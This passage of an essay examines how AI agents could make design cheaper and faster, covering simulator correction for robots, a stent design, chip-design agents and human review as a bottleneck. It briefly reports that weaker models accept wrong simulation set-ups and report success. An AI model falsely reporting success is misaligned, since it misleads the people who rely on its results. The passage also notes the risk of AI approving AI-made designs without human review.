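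An agent then corrected the simulator, using measurements it had asked for and videos of the failures. After that, 66 per cent of the designs that passed in simulation also worked in reality. At the two easier difficulty levels, the figure was 73 per cent, and it rose to 93 per cent after the agents saw their robots fail and redesigned them. People spent about 240 hours building, repairing and testing 135 robots.

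Construction robots could do those 240 hours of work, so cheap building would make AI design more reliable as well as cheaper. This works for machines that can fail safely. A city can't test bridge designs by letting bridges collapse, so its designers would have to rely on simulations that engineers had already checked against many similar bridges. Fewer similar bridges would exist for an original design.

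The stent shows how gains can shrink as tests become more realistic. One of GPT-6 Astra's designs had 25 per cent less strain in the simulation the agent used, but only 14 per cent less in an independent, more detailed one. Nobody has built this design. Starostina and colleagues still have a person set up the simulations, because weaker models accept wrong set-ups and report success. Before doctors could use such a stent, it would also need laboratory tests and trials in patients, which would cost far more than $19.

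### If people go on doing the design

If human engineers finished the same number of new designs every year while output doubled annually, output per new design would be about a thousand times higher after ten years. Factories would make enormous numbers of the same few houses, trucks and solar panels. People who wanted something unusual would have to outbid each other for an engineer's time.

Industry could still double many times because steelworks, machine tools and power stations already have proven designs. Binder assumes no new production methods in calculating the basic growth rates. Engineers would have to adapt the factories for robots, but they could then copy the adapted version. Copying could therefore produce a jump in growth even if design never became cheaper.

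Some design work does grow with the number of sites, because ore and ground conditions differ. If fitting a standard factory to a new site takes 1,000 hours, a million sites a year would require 500,000 engineers, and ten doublings of that rate would require 500 million. Placing many identical factories on one large, flat site would postpone this limit. AI that can adapt proven designs would also postpone it, and seems closer than AI that can invent new ones. The models that Singh and colleagues tested successfully changed an existing part in 59 to 72 per cent of attempts, but drew an acceptable new one in only 5 to 30 per cent.

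Bridges are difficult to standardise, but a city could choose from a few standard spans and build where one fits. It would then pay mainly for the ground survey and the approval. A landmark bridge would still need months of an engineer's work and might cost more than dozens of standard ones.

### If AI does the design

In this case, design cost becomes mostly the cost of computing and testing. The $19 for the stent paid for the language model, and each simulation took about two hours on one computer. Chip design is similar. For Krishna and colleagues' agent, the largest costs were checking the circuits and getting signals through them in time, and a shortage of computers for simulation limited how thoroughly it could test its accelerator. The main delay was waiting for people to review the agent's work.

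More computers would ease the shortage, and robots could build and test the prototypes. Human review is a harder limit. If an engineer must spend a week reviewing each design before it is built, the number of new designs still depends on the number of engineers. Letting AI approve designs made by AI would remove the delay, but a mistake in the checking could then spread to every copy before anyone noticed.

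The scenario would also need much more AI than the word "minimal" suggests. Clearing a jammed conveyor takes practical competence, but designing a new bridge, predicting how it will age and convincing a careful inspector takes much of the mental skill that Hanson thought a singularity required. In 2026, agents can handle well-specified pieces of such work when they can test the results automatically. If they learn to do the rest, they could also design better robots and factories, and the growth rate might rise, as it does in models where machines do the research.
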